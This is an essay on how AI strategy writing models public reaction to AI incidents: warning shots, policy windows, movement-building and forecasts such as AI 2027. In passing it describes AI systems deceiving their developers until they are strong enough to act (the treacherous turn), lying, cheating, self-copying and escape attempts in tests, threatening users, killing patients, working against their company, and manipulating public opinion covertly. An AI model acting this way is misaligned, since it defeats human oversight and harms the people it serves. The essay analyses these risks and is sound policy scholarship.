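# The public in AI strategy writing: warning shots, backlash and forecasts of regulation

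## What it means to treat the public as a reaction

AI strategy writing is a loose body of essays, scenarios, forecasts and formal models about how advanced artificial intelligence will develop and what companies and governments should do in the meantime. It usually describes AI developers and states as having goals, resources and plans. The public tends to appear as part of a prediction that an AI system will cause harm or a scare, people will become alarmed, and politicians will respond with regulation. Forecasters use this prediction to estimate when rules will arrive, and advocates use it to decide what to prepare.

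AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published *Examples of Warning Signs* in 2023, a list of incidents from the history of other technologies. It opens with a version of the chain from event to policy, in which activists point to an event as evidence that a technology is dangerous, public support grows, policymakers feel the pressure, and the policies they adopt affect the industry for decades. For each incident, the list gives the date, place, description, relevance to the activists' concern, amount of harm and resulting policy. It has no heading for who the activists were, what they wanted or what powers they held.

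Harm alone does not explain which cases on that list led to changes in policy. In the Tuskegee study, US researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades without telling them that they had the disease. AI Impacts rates the harm as significant but local, yet the policy result was large. After the press exposed the study in 1972, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which led to review boards for all research on human subjects at federally funded institutions. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory in Wuhan. AI Impacts records some efforts in response to ban "gain-of-function" experiments, which give viruses new abilities, but no significant change of policy. Doubt about where the virus came from must explain part of the difference. The rest may depend on who was pressing for a rule and what they could do to get one. An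 organised public consists of people outside government and the AI industry who act together through groups with members, money, demands and tactics of their own. It can do much more than worried individuals who have never met, because it can sue, strike, campaign against a council or hold up a building permit.

### Reaction functions

Economists have a term for the role that the chain gives the public. A reaction function is a rule that gives one party's behaviour as a function of what others do or what happens to it. The textbook case is a market with two sellers. Suppose both firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1's profit is

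q₁(100 − q₁ − q₂).

Profit peaks where a little more output would add nothing to it, which is where the derivative, 100 − 2q₁ − q₂, equals zero. Firm 1's best output is therefore

q₁ = (100 − q₂)/2.

When its rival makes 40 units, firm 1 makes 30. The price is then 30 and firm 1's profit is 900, whereas making either 20 or 40 units would earn it only 800.

The economist derives this rule from the firm's goal, and can derive a new one when something changes. If firm 1 has a cost of 30 per unit, the same steps give an output of (70 − q₂)/2, or 15 units when the rival makes 40. If production stays free but the owners want as much output as possible without a loss, firm 1 makes 60, even though the rival and the market haven't changed. Someone who knew only that the original firm makes 30 when the rival makes 40 could not have predicted either number. Strategy writing often uses this kind of rule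 for the public, such as "a bad enough incident produces regulation", but leaves out the goals needed to derive a new one.

Reaction functions can also jump. In *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, Osborne describes a firm whose average cost is high at small outputs. It produces either close to its most efficient scale or nothing, so a small change in its rival's behavior can make it stop producing. Campaign groups have start-up costs too, so a public might look inert for years and then act at full strength because a few people had finally covered those costs. An observer who didn't know about the groups would attribute the change to the latest incident.

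### The public as thermostat

Political scientists have a far better reaction function for publics than the one in the chain. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to the device on the wall: when policy is below the level people prefer, they call for more of it, and when policy reaches that level, they stop. In symbols,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the preferred level of policy, P the actual level, and R the demand for more. R rises when people come to want more policy and falls when they get it.

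Wlezien tested the idea on US federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. Surveys had asked Americans every year whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, health, education and other things. Wlezien measured R as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". P* can't be observed directly, so Wlezien used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for defence and expectations about business conditions for social programmes. Other things equal, a 1 per cent real increase in defence appropriations cut net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points. Each additional point of net dislike of the Soviet Union raised that support by about 0.7 points in the same year and 0.6 in the next. The response to social spending was much weaker, at 0.18 points for a 1 per cent increase, and people reacted mostly to total social spending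 rather than to single programmes. The model worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, apparently because people learn little about policy in those fields. The defence estimate uses only fifteen annual observations, though it held up when Wlezien left out the two years with the largest increases.

The thermostat model can explain why demand for regulation fades, which the simple chain leaves open. Wlezien found that the public responded to the appropriations Congress announced and showed no separate response to the money as agencies spent it. If people treat AI law the same way, a new statute could reduce their demand for regulation before anyone had enforced it. The public seems to learn about policy changes through news coverage. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka reported that television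 and newspapers indicate fairly well which way national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole picks this up, including people who follow politics little.

However, the model takes P* as given. An AI incident would enter as a shock that raises P*, but the equation doesn't specify how far, for whom or for how long, which a forecaster needs to know. The scale runs only from less to more, so a parent who wants the right to sue a chatbot company and a union that wants every large model to be licensed both count as "more", although they would write quite different laws. The equation also doesn't include any step by which R becomes P. Wlezien pointed out that American opinion grew more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, which would hardly have happened if policymakers had simply followed it.

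In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues find that the thermostat model fits partisan issues, but that opinion on cultural change follows long trends in social values. Applying the model to AI therefore assumes that AI will turn out to be a partisan issue.

### Events and policy windows

The event that starts the chain has several names, which writers often treat as synonyms. In one invented case, an AI agent that manages prescriptions for a group of hospitals alters doses for one afternoon, and four patients die before staff notice.

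In political science, the hospital deaths are a *focusing event* if the news is sudden, harmful and widely noticed enough to push the issue onto the political agenda. They are a *warning shot* if observers expect them to convince people that something worse is possible, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong. AI Impacts also quotes a narrower usage in which only a global catastrophe qualifies, so two writers who disagree about whether a warning shot will come may have different events in mind. AI Impacts takes the term *fire alarm* from a 2017 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The deaths would be a fire alarm in this sense if they made it common knowledge that the time to act had come and that nobody would look foolish for acting. An event could do that without hurting anyone. A *trigger event*, a term from the theory of protest, is a shocking and highly publicised incident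 that shows people a social problem vividly.

*Moral panic* describes a public response, a wave of alarm that somebody judges to be out of proportion to the harm behind it. A critic who used the phrase about the hospital case would first have to decide how much alarm four deaths and the chance of more deserve, and people often disagree about that.

Attention to an event is only part of what a law requires. In a 1984 study of the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period when attention, a ready proposal and favorable political conditions coincide, so that a law can pass. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis,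 2016) explains that the streams move at different speeds. Attention can shift to a new problem in a day, while a proposal may need years of papers, hearings and redrafting before specialists find it feasible, affordable and acceptable. Advocates therefore prepare solutions in advance and wait for a problem that fits them. Most windows close unused. Even a major event may fail to hold attention unless it confirms a worry that people already had, and sometimes attention lasts only because policymakers know that a solution exists.

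On this account, an incident can determine when a law passes, but much of the law's content comes from work people did years earlier. The framework has a weakness as a tool for prediction, because it is easy to identify a policy window after a law has passed. Researchers have applied it hundreds of times, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the complaint that many of these studies failed to define or measure its main concepts consistently. The claim about preparation is easier to check, because drafts, campaigns and memberships leave dated records.

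### Lippmann and Dewey

Two American writers disagreed in the 1920s about whether ordinary members of the public can be among those who prepare for a crisis. Lippmann (1925), in *The phantom public*, thought that as a rule they cannot. He was a journalist who spent most of his working time on public affairs, and he confessed that even he could not keep up with what democratic theory expected of a citizen. People have livings to earn and children to raise. On nearly every question they are outsiders who can accept or reject what insiders propose, but cannot draft it, bargain over it or carry it out. They will not see a problem coming much before the crisis is obvious, and they will not stay with it long afterwards. "The public will arrive in the middle of the third act", Lippmann wrote, and leave before the last curtain. He saw public opinion as a reserve of force that should be used in a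 crisis to back whichever side seems to stand for a workable rule.

This is close to the public of AI strategy writing, with one difference. Lippmann thought public opinion could not start anything. "Somebody must challenge arbitrary power first", and only then can the public come to that person's aid. Organised challengers are therefore essential to his theory, but he did not count them as part of the public.

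In *The public and its problems*, Dewey (1927) defined a public as the people who are indirectly and seriously affected by dealings between others, and who therefore share an interest in controlling those dealings. A deal is private if its effects stay between the people who make it. A public exists before it can act, because its members first have to perceive the effects, trace them to their source, and find representatives and agencies to look after their interest. Dewey argued that new technology makes this harder because it creates new publics faster than political institutions change, and the old institutions obstruct the new publics. American farmers after the First World War were an example. They suffered from falling prices and heavy mortgages but could not see, let alone control, the economic relations behind them.

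Lippmann and Dewey agreed on much of the evidence. Dewey acknowledged a debt to Lippmann, and described city politics as flare-ups of intense interest followed by indifference. But they disagreed about the cause. Lippmann thought the public's attention was intermittent because people have little time, and he took this as a fixed premise of popular government. Dewey blamed poor communication and outdated institutions, so he thought it could change, though he offered no plan for his remedy, a revival of local community life. If Lippmann is right, a reaction function is a fair summary of the public and a forecaster loses little by using one. If Dewey is right, the size and direction of the reaction depend on how far the affected people had organised before the event, and a forecaster who ignores that will overestimate some reactions and underestimate others.

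Dated facts about particular cases can help to decide between them, and four questions bring those facts out.

1. What happened? The answer needs the harm, the date on which people learned of it, and how firmly anyone could trace it to the technology.
2. Who was organised before it happened? This covers the members, money, allies, expertise and drafted proposals that a group already had, together called its organised capacity. Groups that formed in response to the incident belong in the record too, but with their later date.
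3. What did they demand? A ban, a safety test, compensation and a local veto are different goals, and a law can meet one of them while leaving the others untouched.
4. What rule followed, where, and how soon? The step from an incident to a binding rule is called conversion, and any forecast of regulation needs a probability for it. A state law within a year, a national statute after a decade and no law at all are three different outcomes, even if the public was equally alarmed each time.

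## The argument over AI warning shots

For more than a decade, people who work on AI safety have argued about whether a frightening but survivable AI incident would make governments act. They disagree about whether such an incident will happen, whether anyone would recognise it, and whether the response would help. Most say much less about who would demand the response or what those people would want.

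### Early doubts

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect no useful warning from a dangerous AI. Suppose a system has goals that its developers would reject, and can work out that they would switch it off if they knew. It then has a reason to cooperate while it is weak and turn on them once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Such a system would behave like a safe one in tests, so even years of good behaviour would be little evidence that it was safe.

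Bostrom expected accidents with weaker systems, but thought people could learn the wrong lesson from them. In one of his scenarios, a driverless truck crashes into traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Some people call for tighter regulation, while others want smarter software that makes fewer mistakes. Falling accident rates seem to prove the second group right. By the time a system is smart enough to deceive its developers, everyone has years of evidence that AI gets safer as it gets smarter.

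Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, was about how people take cues from one another. It drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky expected that nothing would remove the fear of looking foolish over artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities), because some respected experts would go on calling it distant until very late. But the students in the experiment were strangers who had no chance to agree beforehand on what smoke would mean. People who had agreed could have left the room together without an alarm.

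### Fear without understanding

By 2022 many people in the field held the more hopeful view that a major AI disaster would lead governments to curtail AI research. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued against this view that year. He had in mind an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly, so roughly 300 deaths or more.

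He argued that a good outcome requires people to get many things right at once, and a disaster changes only how afraid they are. In his example, ten things each have a one in ten chance of coming right by luck, so all ten would come right once in ten billion tries. If a disaster made people suitably afraid, the other nine would still all come right only once in a billion. Bensinger listed ways a frightened response could make matters worse. The strictest rules might fall on the most careful developers, because they work in the countries most likely to regulate. A government might ban private work and build the same system itself. Other people might conclude from the disaster that AI is powerful and deserves far more investment.

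The calculation depends on treating the response as a series of random draws. One reader objected that a disaster is a specific piece of evidence, and Bensinger replied that its effects could still go in unexpected directions. A larger problem is that a legislature with a finished bill in front of it doesn't respond at random. In Kingdon's terms, Bensinger described a policy window that opens when specialists have no proposal ready. The public in his account varies only in how afraid it is. He had more hope for slow changes in experts' beliefs, and gave the example of an excellent podcast on AI risk becoming popular among machine learning researchers.

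The essayist Gwern Branwen doubted that people would recognise a warning. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern pointed out that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, since otherwise people would call it a disaster. Observers therefore have to infer the danger, which makes a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is promising only to worry once something convinces them.

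Gwern's example was Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, so people found them funny and made memes and music about the persona. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Engineers call a similar pattern the normalisation of deviance. A fault causes no harm, so staff conclude that it is harmless and carry on until several faults coincide and cause an industrial accident. Early attempts by AI systems to deceive or escape would probably be clumsy, and each failure would make the next attempt seem more ordinary.

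Harmless events do sometimes alarm a whole country, however. The essay *Warning Shots* recalls the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. An American admiral dismissed it as a piece of iron that almost anyone could launch. Most Americans already knew vaguely about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and missile tests, but they grasped the danger only after the launch, because a rocket that could carry a satellite over their heads could also carry a warhead. Sputnik is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that a scare will slow AI down, because it set off the space race, in which the United States built more of the technology that had frightened it.

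Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say warnings may come, but the damage will not grow in proportion to the danger. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. AI models had already lied, cheated and tried to copy themselves in laboratory tests, and the public had reacted little, partly because the behavior was rare and the settings were artificial.

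A disaster that killed many people would be harder to dismiss, but it would almost certainly involve an AI much weaker than the kind they fear most, and it might lead people to the wrong remedy. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, the developer could say that the chatbot had been too stupid to see through the trick and that the solution was a smarter one. This is close to Bostrom's story of the truck and the drone. Together with Gwern's argument, it poses a problem for advocates of waiting, because harmless incidents are easy to dismiss and harmful ones can be used to argue for more capable AI.

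Yudkowsky and Soares do think that prepared people could use a disaster, even one with little connection to their cause. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an opportunity. Similarly, politicians could use a minor AI catastrophe to ban superintelligence if some people in government already wanted a ban. In this account, officials need aims and plans, while the public's mood allows them to act.

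### Elmore's three conditions

Holly Elmore was one of the first people in the debate to argue from the position of an organiser. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, and in May 2025 she attacked the hope that a disaster would bring the campaign easy support. In her view a warning shot works only under three conditions:

1. It gives people information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
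2. They can recognise this quickly.
3. It points to an appropriate next step.

The first condition, that people have decided what an event would mean before it happens, matters most. Elmore used herself as the example. She had followed arguments in linguistics about whether a machine could ever use language like a person, and believed that if one learned to do so without hand-written rules, much more was within reach. When she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she drew that conclusion at once, left her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months. Hundreds of millions of people have since used ChatGPT without becoming activists, which fits her claim that the preparation matters more than the event. But her account describes only her own conversion, so it can't show how many others could be prepared in the same way.

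She then described what would happen without preparation. In her scenario, an AI system runs the machines in intensive care units at many hospitals. It calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them.

In this scenario, an AI kills patients at several hospitals, and the news comes out one hospital at a time. The AI used different methods in different places, so investigators start with different clues, and each hospital's lawyers prefer whatever explanation protects their client. The national press first reports a power cut. Another hospital, relying on an IT worker's account, blames a faulty software update, and commentators begin to discuss the poor state of medical technology. One family suspects that somebody murdered their relative and that the other deaths were collateral damage. Many people have settled on an explanation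 before the scale of the event is clear. By the time an investigation finds the cause, much of the public has moved on. The AI industry may try to suppress the finding, or people may not believe it. Those who accept it disagree about what follows, and some debate whether such patients should have been kept alive at all. People worry less the next time an AI might have killed someone, because they have heard such claims before.

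The example makes attribution harder than it would be in many real accidents, since few causes of death vary so much between hospitals. But the steps in it are separate, and a group could prepare for each one. Patients' families with a lawyer could demand the machines' records. A nurses' union with members at several hospitals might notice the pattern before the press did. More generally, Elmore wanted campaigners to teach a simple view of AI in advance, so that after any alarming event people would think of pausing the activity, investigating it and getting the consent of those affected before it resumed.

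She therefore treated the public partly as an audience and partly as an organisation. She wrote about educating people to receive a warning properly, and PauseAI US had already chosen the demand they would make. But she also wrote about petitions, volunteers, ties with institutions and long conversations with strangers, which produce members who can act between disasters. The demand for consent would also give affected people a say, which they might use to ask for something other than a pause.

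Several readers defended a stronger version of the idea Elmore was attacking. One suggested that people should hope for windows of opportunity instead of disasters. If attention comes in bursts, this reader argued, it makes sense for an organisation to keep finished policy proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials before asking them for anything, and avoid losing credibility by making claims that will sound reasonable only later. Elmore accepted all of this, but said that someone still had to do the slow work of persuasion, or people wouldn't see the event as support for the campaign. Another reader thought she had chosen a weak version of the warning-shot idea to criticise. She replied that she had never heard a stronger one, and that educating people first was the strong version.

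A third objection was that accidents are useful mainly to engineers. The political will to make aviation safe already exists, and crash investigators supply the details that show designers what to change. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. They argue that crash investigators and NASA's engineers understood their machines well enough to trace a failure to a particular wire or valve, but that AI developers can't yet do this and usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare.

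### Eight criteria and a pandemic

In 2026 a group affiliated with MIRI turned these scattered objections into a checklist of eight criteria for whether a warning shot would lead to effective action against superintelligence. The group applied seven of them to several kinds of disaster, including a pandemic that someone caused with help from AI.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-assisted pandemic |
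|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Met: AI has already increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Uncertain: a severe outbreak could absorb governments while AI development continued |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Met |
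| Unexpected | It falls outside what observers thought plausible | Met |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response availability | A worked-out policy exists, with well-placed advocates | Left out of the analysis |

Attributing an outbreak to AI is the first serious obstacle. As with COVID-19, scientists might not agree on where a new virus came from. Even if they could trace it to a laboratory, they would then have to show that AI had given its makers real help, and the virus itself might carry no sign of this. The AI developer's records could contain the evidence, but companies may keep old conversations only if their software has flagged them as dangerous, and software that failed to stop a conversation may also have failed to flag it. The company would also have to cooperate despite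 having reasons to hide the misuse. The attacker might have spread the work over several accounts and models, and a competent one would avoid any service that seemed likely to monitor its users.

A backlash is doubtful even if the records turn up. Scientists would probably be using AI to develop the vaccine, and developers have long advertised its medical benefits. Governments could reasonably decide to spend more on AI for detecting outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They might also do little, judging by the response to COVID-19. It caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and countries have since made only modest investments in protective equipment, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air.

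A list of necessary conditions tends to make success look unlikely. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of seven independent criteria, its chance of meeting all seven would be 21 per cent. The true figure would be higher because the real criteria aren't independent. A sudden and unexpected event, for example, is also more likely to make a strong impression. Some of the criteria may not be necessary either. The group accepts that society might wake up to AI risk without a sudden event, though it thinks this much harder.

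The group left out response availability because it depends little on which disaster occurs. That makes sense for comparing disasters, but it removes the criterion that could explain why the same disaster leads to a law in one country and nothing in another. Attribution and backlash also depend on more than the event. The criteria require only that people believe AI was responsible, and campaigners, journalists and lawyers all influence that belief. A lawsuit, for example, can force a company to hand over records it would never have volunteered. The advocates in the eighth criterion are a partial exception to the usual picture of the public because they have a proposal of their own, while everyone else on the list has to notice the event, feel it and become hostile.

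### Preparing a response, or doing without a disaster

Some writers argued early in 2026 that pessimism about warning shots was out of date. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system that can wait for years, but developers now replace their models every few months. A model that could foresee its replacement might try something clumsy while it still had the chance. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could be skilled enough to attempt an escape but too limited to succeed. If partial failures are likely and their meaning will be unclear, it makes sense to decide on the response beforehand. People who commit to a rule before they know which company will be at fault are less likely to bend it later out of panic or self-interest.

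The same people saw that researchers who are waiting for a warning have a motive to exaggerate weak evidence, and perhaps even to stage an incident. One reader compared the field to the boy who cried wolf and thought it could raise only a limited number of alarms before people stopped believing it.

*How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* makes a related case for preparation. Safety washing means making token gestures towards safety for appearances. The essay argues that gradual coalition-building is unlikely to overcome the industry's incentives, and that advocates should prepare plans and organisations for a sudden change in which policies people consider acceptable. It ranks an AI disaster as the most plausible cause of such a change and mass unemployment as the second.

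The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a more official form of preparation, a framework developed by Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven M. Kelly for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI systems and reporting them to policymakers. This could help with attribution, because officials could compare a new incident with a record of earlier ones. But the warnings would go from specialists to governments, and an official who receives one may still have no political reason to act.

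In August 2026 a writer who had followed the debate for more than fifteen years argued that creating the political will to regulate AI does not require a disaster. The writer said concern had grown steadily for years and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses, public statements by experts, or incidents that hurt nobody, such as the one that July involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, could be enough. The main argument was that the usual comparisons with other technologies are misleading, because politicians could wait for an accident before regulating most of those without risking their own lives. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so once they understand this they should treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. The writer noted that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

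The nuclear comparison supports only half of this. The governments that first understood the danger used that knowledge to build the bomb. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms and built thousands of warheads. Fear for their own lives may make politicians act, but they could respond by either stopping or hurrying. One reader also doubted that abstract reasoning moves most people, and suggested using detailed fictional scenarios such as *AI 2027* to let them experience a disaster without the deaths. The August argument rests on a higher opinion of ordinary people than most of the others, since it depends on their being able to understand the danger once they pay attention. It still leaves them nothing to decide, because anyone who understands is supposed to reach the same conclusion.

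### A movement with other aims

PauseAI, an international campaign, argues that the issue lacks voters who care enough about it to reward or punish politicians over it. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that they agreed with its organisers but could not act without public support. PauseAI used this story in an appeal for funds, so it had an incentive to find it persuasive. But the story fits Kingdon's account, in which a finished proposal still needs favourable politics.

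Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raised the opposite worry in 2025, that a mass movement would be hard to steer. People might join because of their jobs, their children or their electricity bills. Leaders who wanted safety tests for the most advanced models would then have to take up those demands or lose the members who made them. The movement could also make enemies that a small group of experts would have avoided. This is a good reason for an expert with one policy in mind not to start a movement. Leicht is also one of the few writers in the debate to take seriously the possibility that the public has aims of its own. Dewey would have regarded the disagreement as ordinary politics, since people affected in different ways have different interests.

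Declining to build a movement doesn't keep the public quiet, however. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety groups condemned. The article suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable, because specialists had spread alarm about extinction before they built a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. One attack is weak evidence for a general claim about movements, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that the public will either follow experts or stay inactive.

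A protest in London in early 2026 gave some idea of what a mixed coalition looks like. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the organisers had support from Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against British data centres on the same weekend. The AI company Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon that week, and the reporter expected everyone to be talking about it. But the protesters who were asked had not been following the dispute and had evidently come for other reasons.

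### Evidence from forecasters and from British adults

Very little of this debate rests on data about how people change their minds. One exception is a study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and their colleagues brought together 22 domain experts and general forecasters who disagreed about whether AI threatened humanity in the coming century. The study followed a 2022 tournament that had exposed large disagreements of this kind. The researchers asked participants which events by 2030 would change their estimates of the danger, and by how much. One candidate was a series of escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage.

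The sceptics expected a run of deadly disasters to raise their probability of existential catastrophe from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, which would leave most of the disagreement in place. The rise is small in percentage points more because they started from a very low estimate than because they ignored the evidence. It is a tenfold change in odds, and evidence of the same strength would take a person who started at 20 per cent to about 72 per cent.

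The already concerned group expected its estimate to fall, mostly because it thought society would respond to the warnings. A disaster can be evidence that AI is dangerous and can also lead governments to make it safer, so a small change in the estimate may be the net result of two large changes in opposite directions.

In the study, 22 selected people estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. Most voters will never make such an estimate, and they don't need one to want a law. A voter who put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably support strict licensing, and one who put it at zero could want the same law because a chatbot had harmed a relative. The study is good evidence that a disaster would not end the argument among forecasters, but it doesn't show how many people would demand regulation, or what kind they would want.

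Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed a more direct test of people's willingness to act. Its funding proposal on the website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and want more regulation, and the few of them who take any action. The organisation planned to describe different harms to different people, then measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

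The resulting trial, from March 2026, covered 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned people to read about different harms, so differences between the groups should reflect what they read rather than who they were. On the index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. These scores are index points, not percentages of people. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

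The ranking counts against a strategy that relies on teaching the public to fear extinction. It also shows that people can be concerned about a harm without being moved to act on it, because job losses are often the first AI harm that people mention in surveys but ranked well below environmental harm here. The harms that most moved people to act tended to be local and immediate, and people could see something to do about them. A disaster might change the order, since extinction would no longer seem remote if AI had just killed several thousand people, but the trial didn't test that. Arguments about extinction can also work better on other audiences. ControlAI, a small campaign group, has used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

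An earlier message test had similar results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is a joint paper by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State. According to the Centre's *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, the paper tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk performed worst of all the themes. Messages about jobs and children did better. The paper offers three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect extinction with anything in their own lives.

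Both tests measured individuals shortly after they read a message. Signing a petition takes a minute, but a campaign for a law may take years and needs people who keep coming to meetings after news coverage fades. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research that credits nearly 300 interest groups with a measurable effect on American policy since 1945.

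## The public in AI scenarios, forecasts and race models

People who argue about warning shots can be vague about what the public will do and when. Scenario writers who tell a story month by month must be more specific, because they have to date the protest and decide whether it has any effect. Formal modellers must be more specific still, because they have to write down every move that each player can make.

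### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and soon builds AI far beyond human ability. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and is intended as a prediction, not advice. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the AI eventually kills humanity, while in the "slowdown" ending, a committee of officials and executives stays in control of it. The passages below cover people's political reactions to AI and leave out those where the public appears only as customers.

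| When | What sets people off | What they do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and many people fear for theirs | 10,000 people protest in Washington | Nothing |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap AI worker | 60 per cent disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 per cent approve | Nothing |
| August 2027 | AI stays unpopular | OpenBrain's net approval falls towards −40 | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then turns back to the race with China |
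| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest AI may be working against the company | A massive backlash; 20 per cent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | Congress sends subpoenas, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain |
| October 2027, slowdown | The same leak | "Immense public pressure" | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and Congress pays displaced workers |
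| November 2027, race | China offers concessions in return for a pause | Most Americans favour talks | Nothing |
| 2028–2029, race | AI takes over the economy | Most people are content, and a few post angry messages | Nothing |
| February–March 2028, slowdown | Job losses speed up before an election | Voters mostly want AI to stop | Candidates promise a safety net and toughness towards OpenBrain's leaders |
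| July 2028, slowdown | The United States and China negotiate a treaty | People favour a deal and celebrate it | It helps the treaty along, and the Vice President rises in the polls |
| September 2028, slowdown | The election approaches | People ask at town halls who controls the AI | The Vice President gives a vague answer and goes on to win |
| About 2030, slowdown | Discontent with one-party rule in China | Mass protests for democracy | The government falls in a coup that AI systems had planned for years |

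The leak matters most, and the public reacts to it in the same way in both endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI. In the other, two of the ten members vote differently, and it decides 6–4 to slow down. *AI 2027* gives public pressure as one reason for the vote to slow down, along with the members' own fears, so the public's greatest influence is to help swing a close vote it takes no part in. The scenario doesn't explain why the same pressure fails to move the members in the other ending.

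The outcry leads to very little law. The Oversight Committee is added through a government contract, and the only statute provides payments like those Americans received during COVID-19. The story's explanation is that people can't agree on a complaint. Some want AI shut down, some want to race faster, some want the government to save them, and some blame the government for the whole problem. Activists talk about a basic income and open-source software. No group in the story signs up any of these people as members, picks a demand and bargains for it.

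The White House does give in to one protest in *AI 2027*. After the leak, it considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea when the company's employees object. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why they succeeded. They could hardly have threatened to halt the research, since AI was doing nearly all of it by then. But they had a common employer and a single demand, and the marchers in Washington seem to have had neither.

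Other parties in the scenario also try to change the public's mood. Chinese and Russian bots amplify the backlash. In May 2028 the American government releases a superhuman AI with instructions to make people feel better about AI, and doesn't tell the public about the instructions.

*AI 2027* has a serious argument for giving the public so small a part. Its summary predicts that people will not know what the best systems can do. The public already sees new abilities months after the developers do, and a few months will make an enormous difference once AI speeds up research. By Dewey's definition, a public has to perceive what affects it before it can act, and in the scenario the public learns of the crucial system from a newspaper in October 2027. In the race ending, December is probably the last month in which anyone could have stopped the AI, and two months is too short a time to found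 a movement and pass a law. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes both countries as pursuing full automation "over public objections", so the group did consider the public and predicted that its objections would fail.

That prediction depends on what the public was doing before October 2027. A fast crisis makes earlier preparation more valuable, because groups that already have lawyers, members and a draft bill can act in days. In the story, most of a year passes between the march in Washington and the vote, but what the marchers did in that time isn't described.

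### Scenarios with a smaller and a larger backlash

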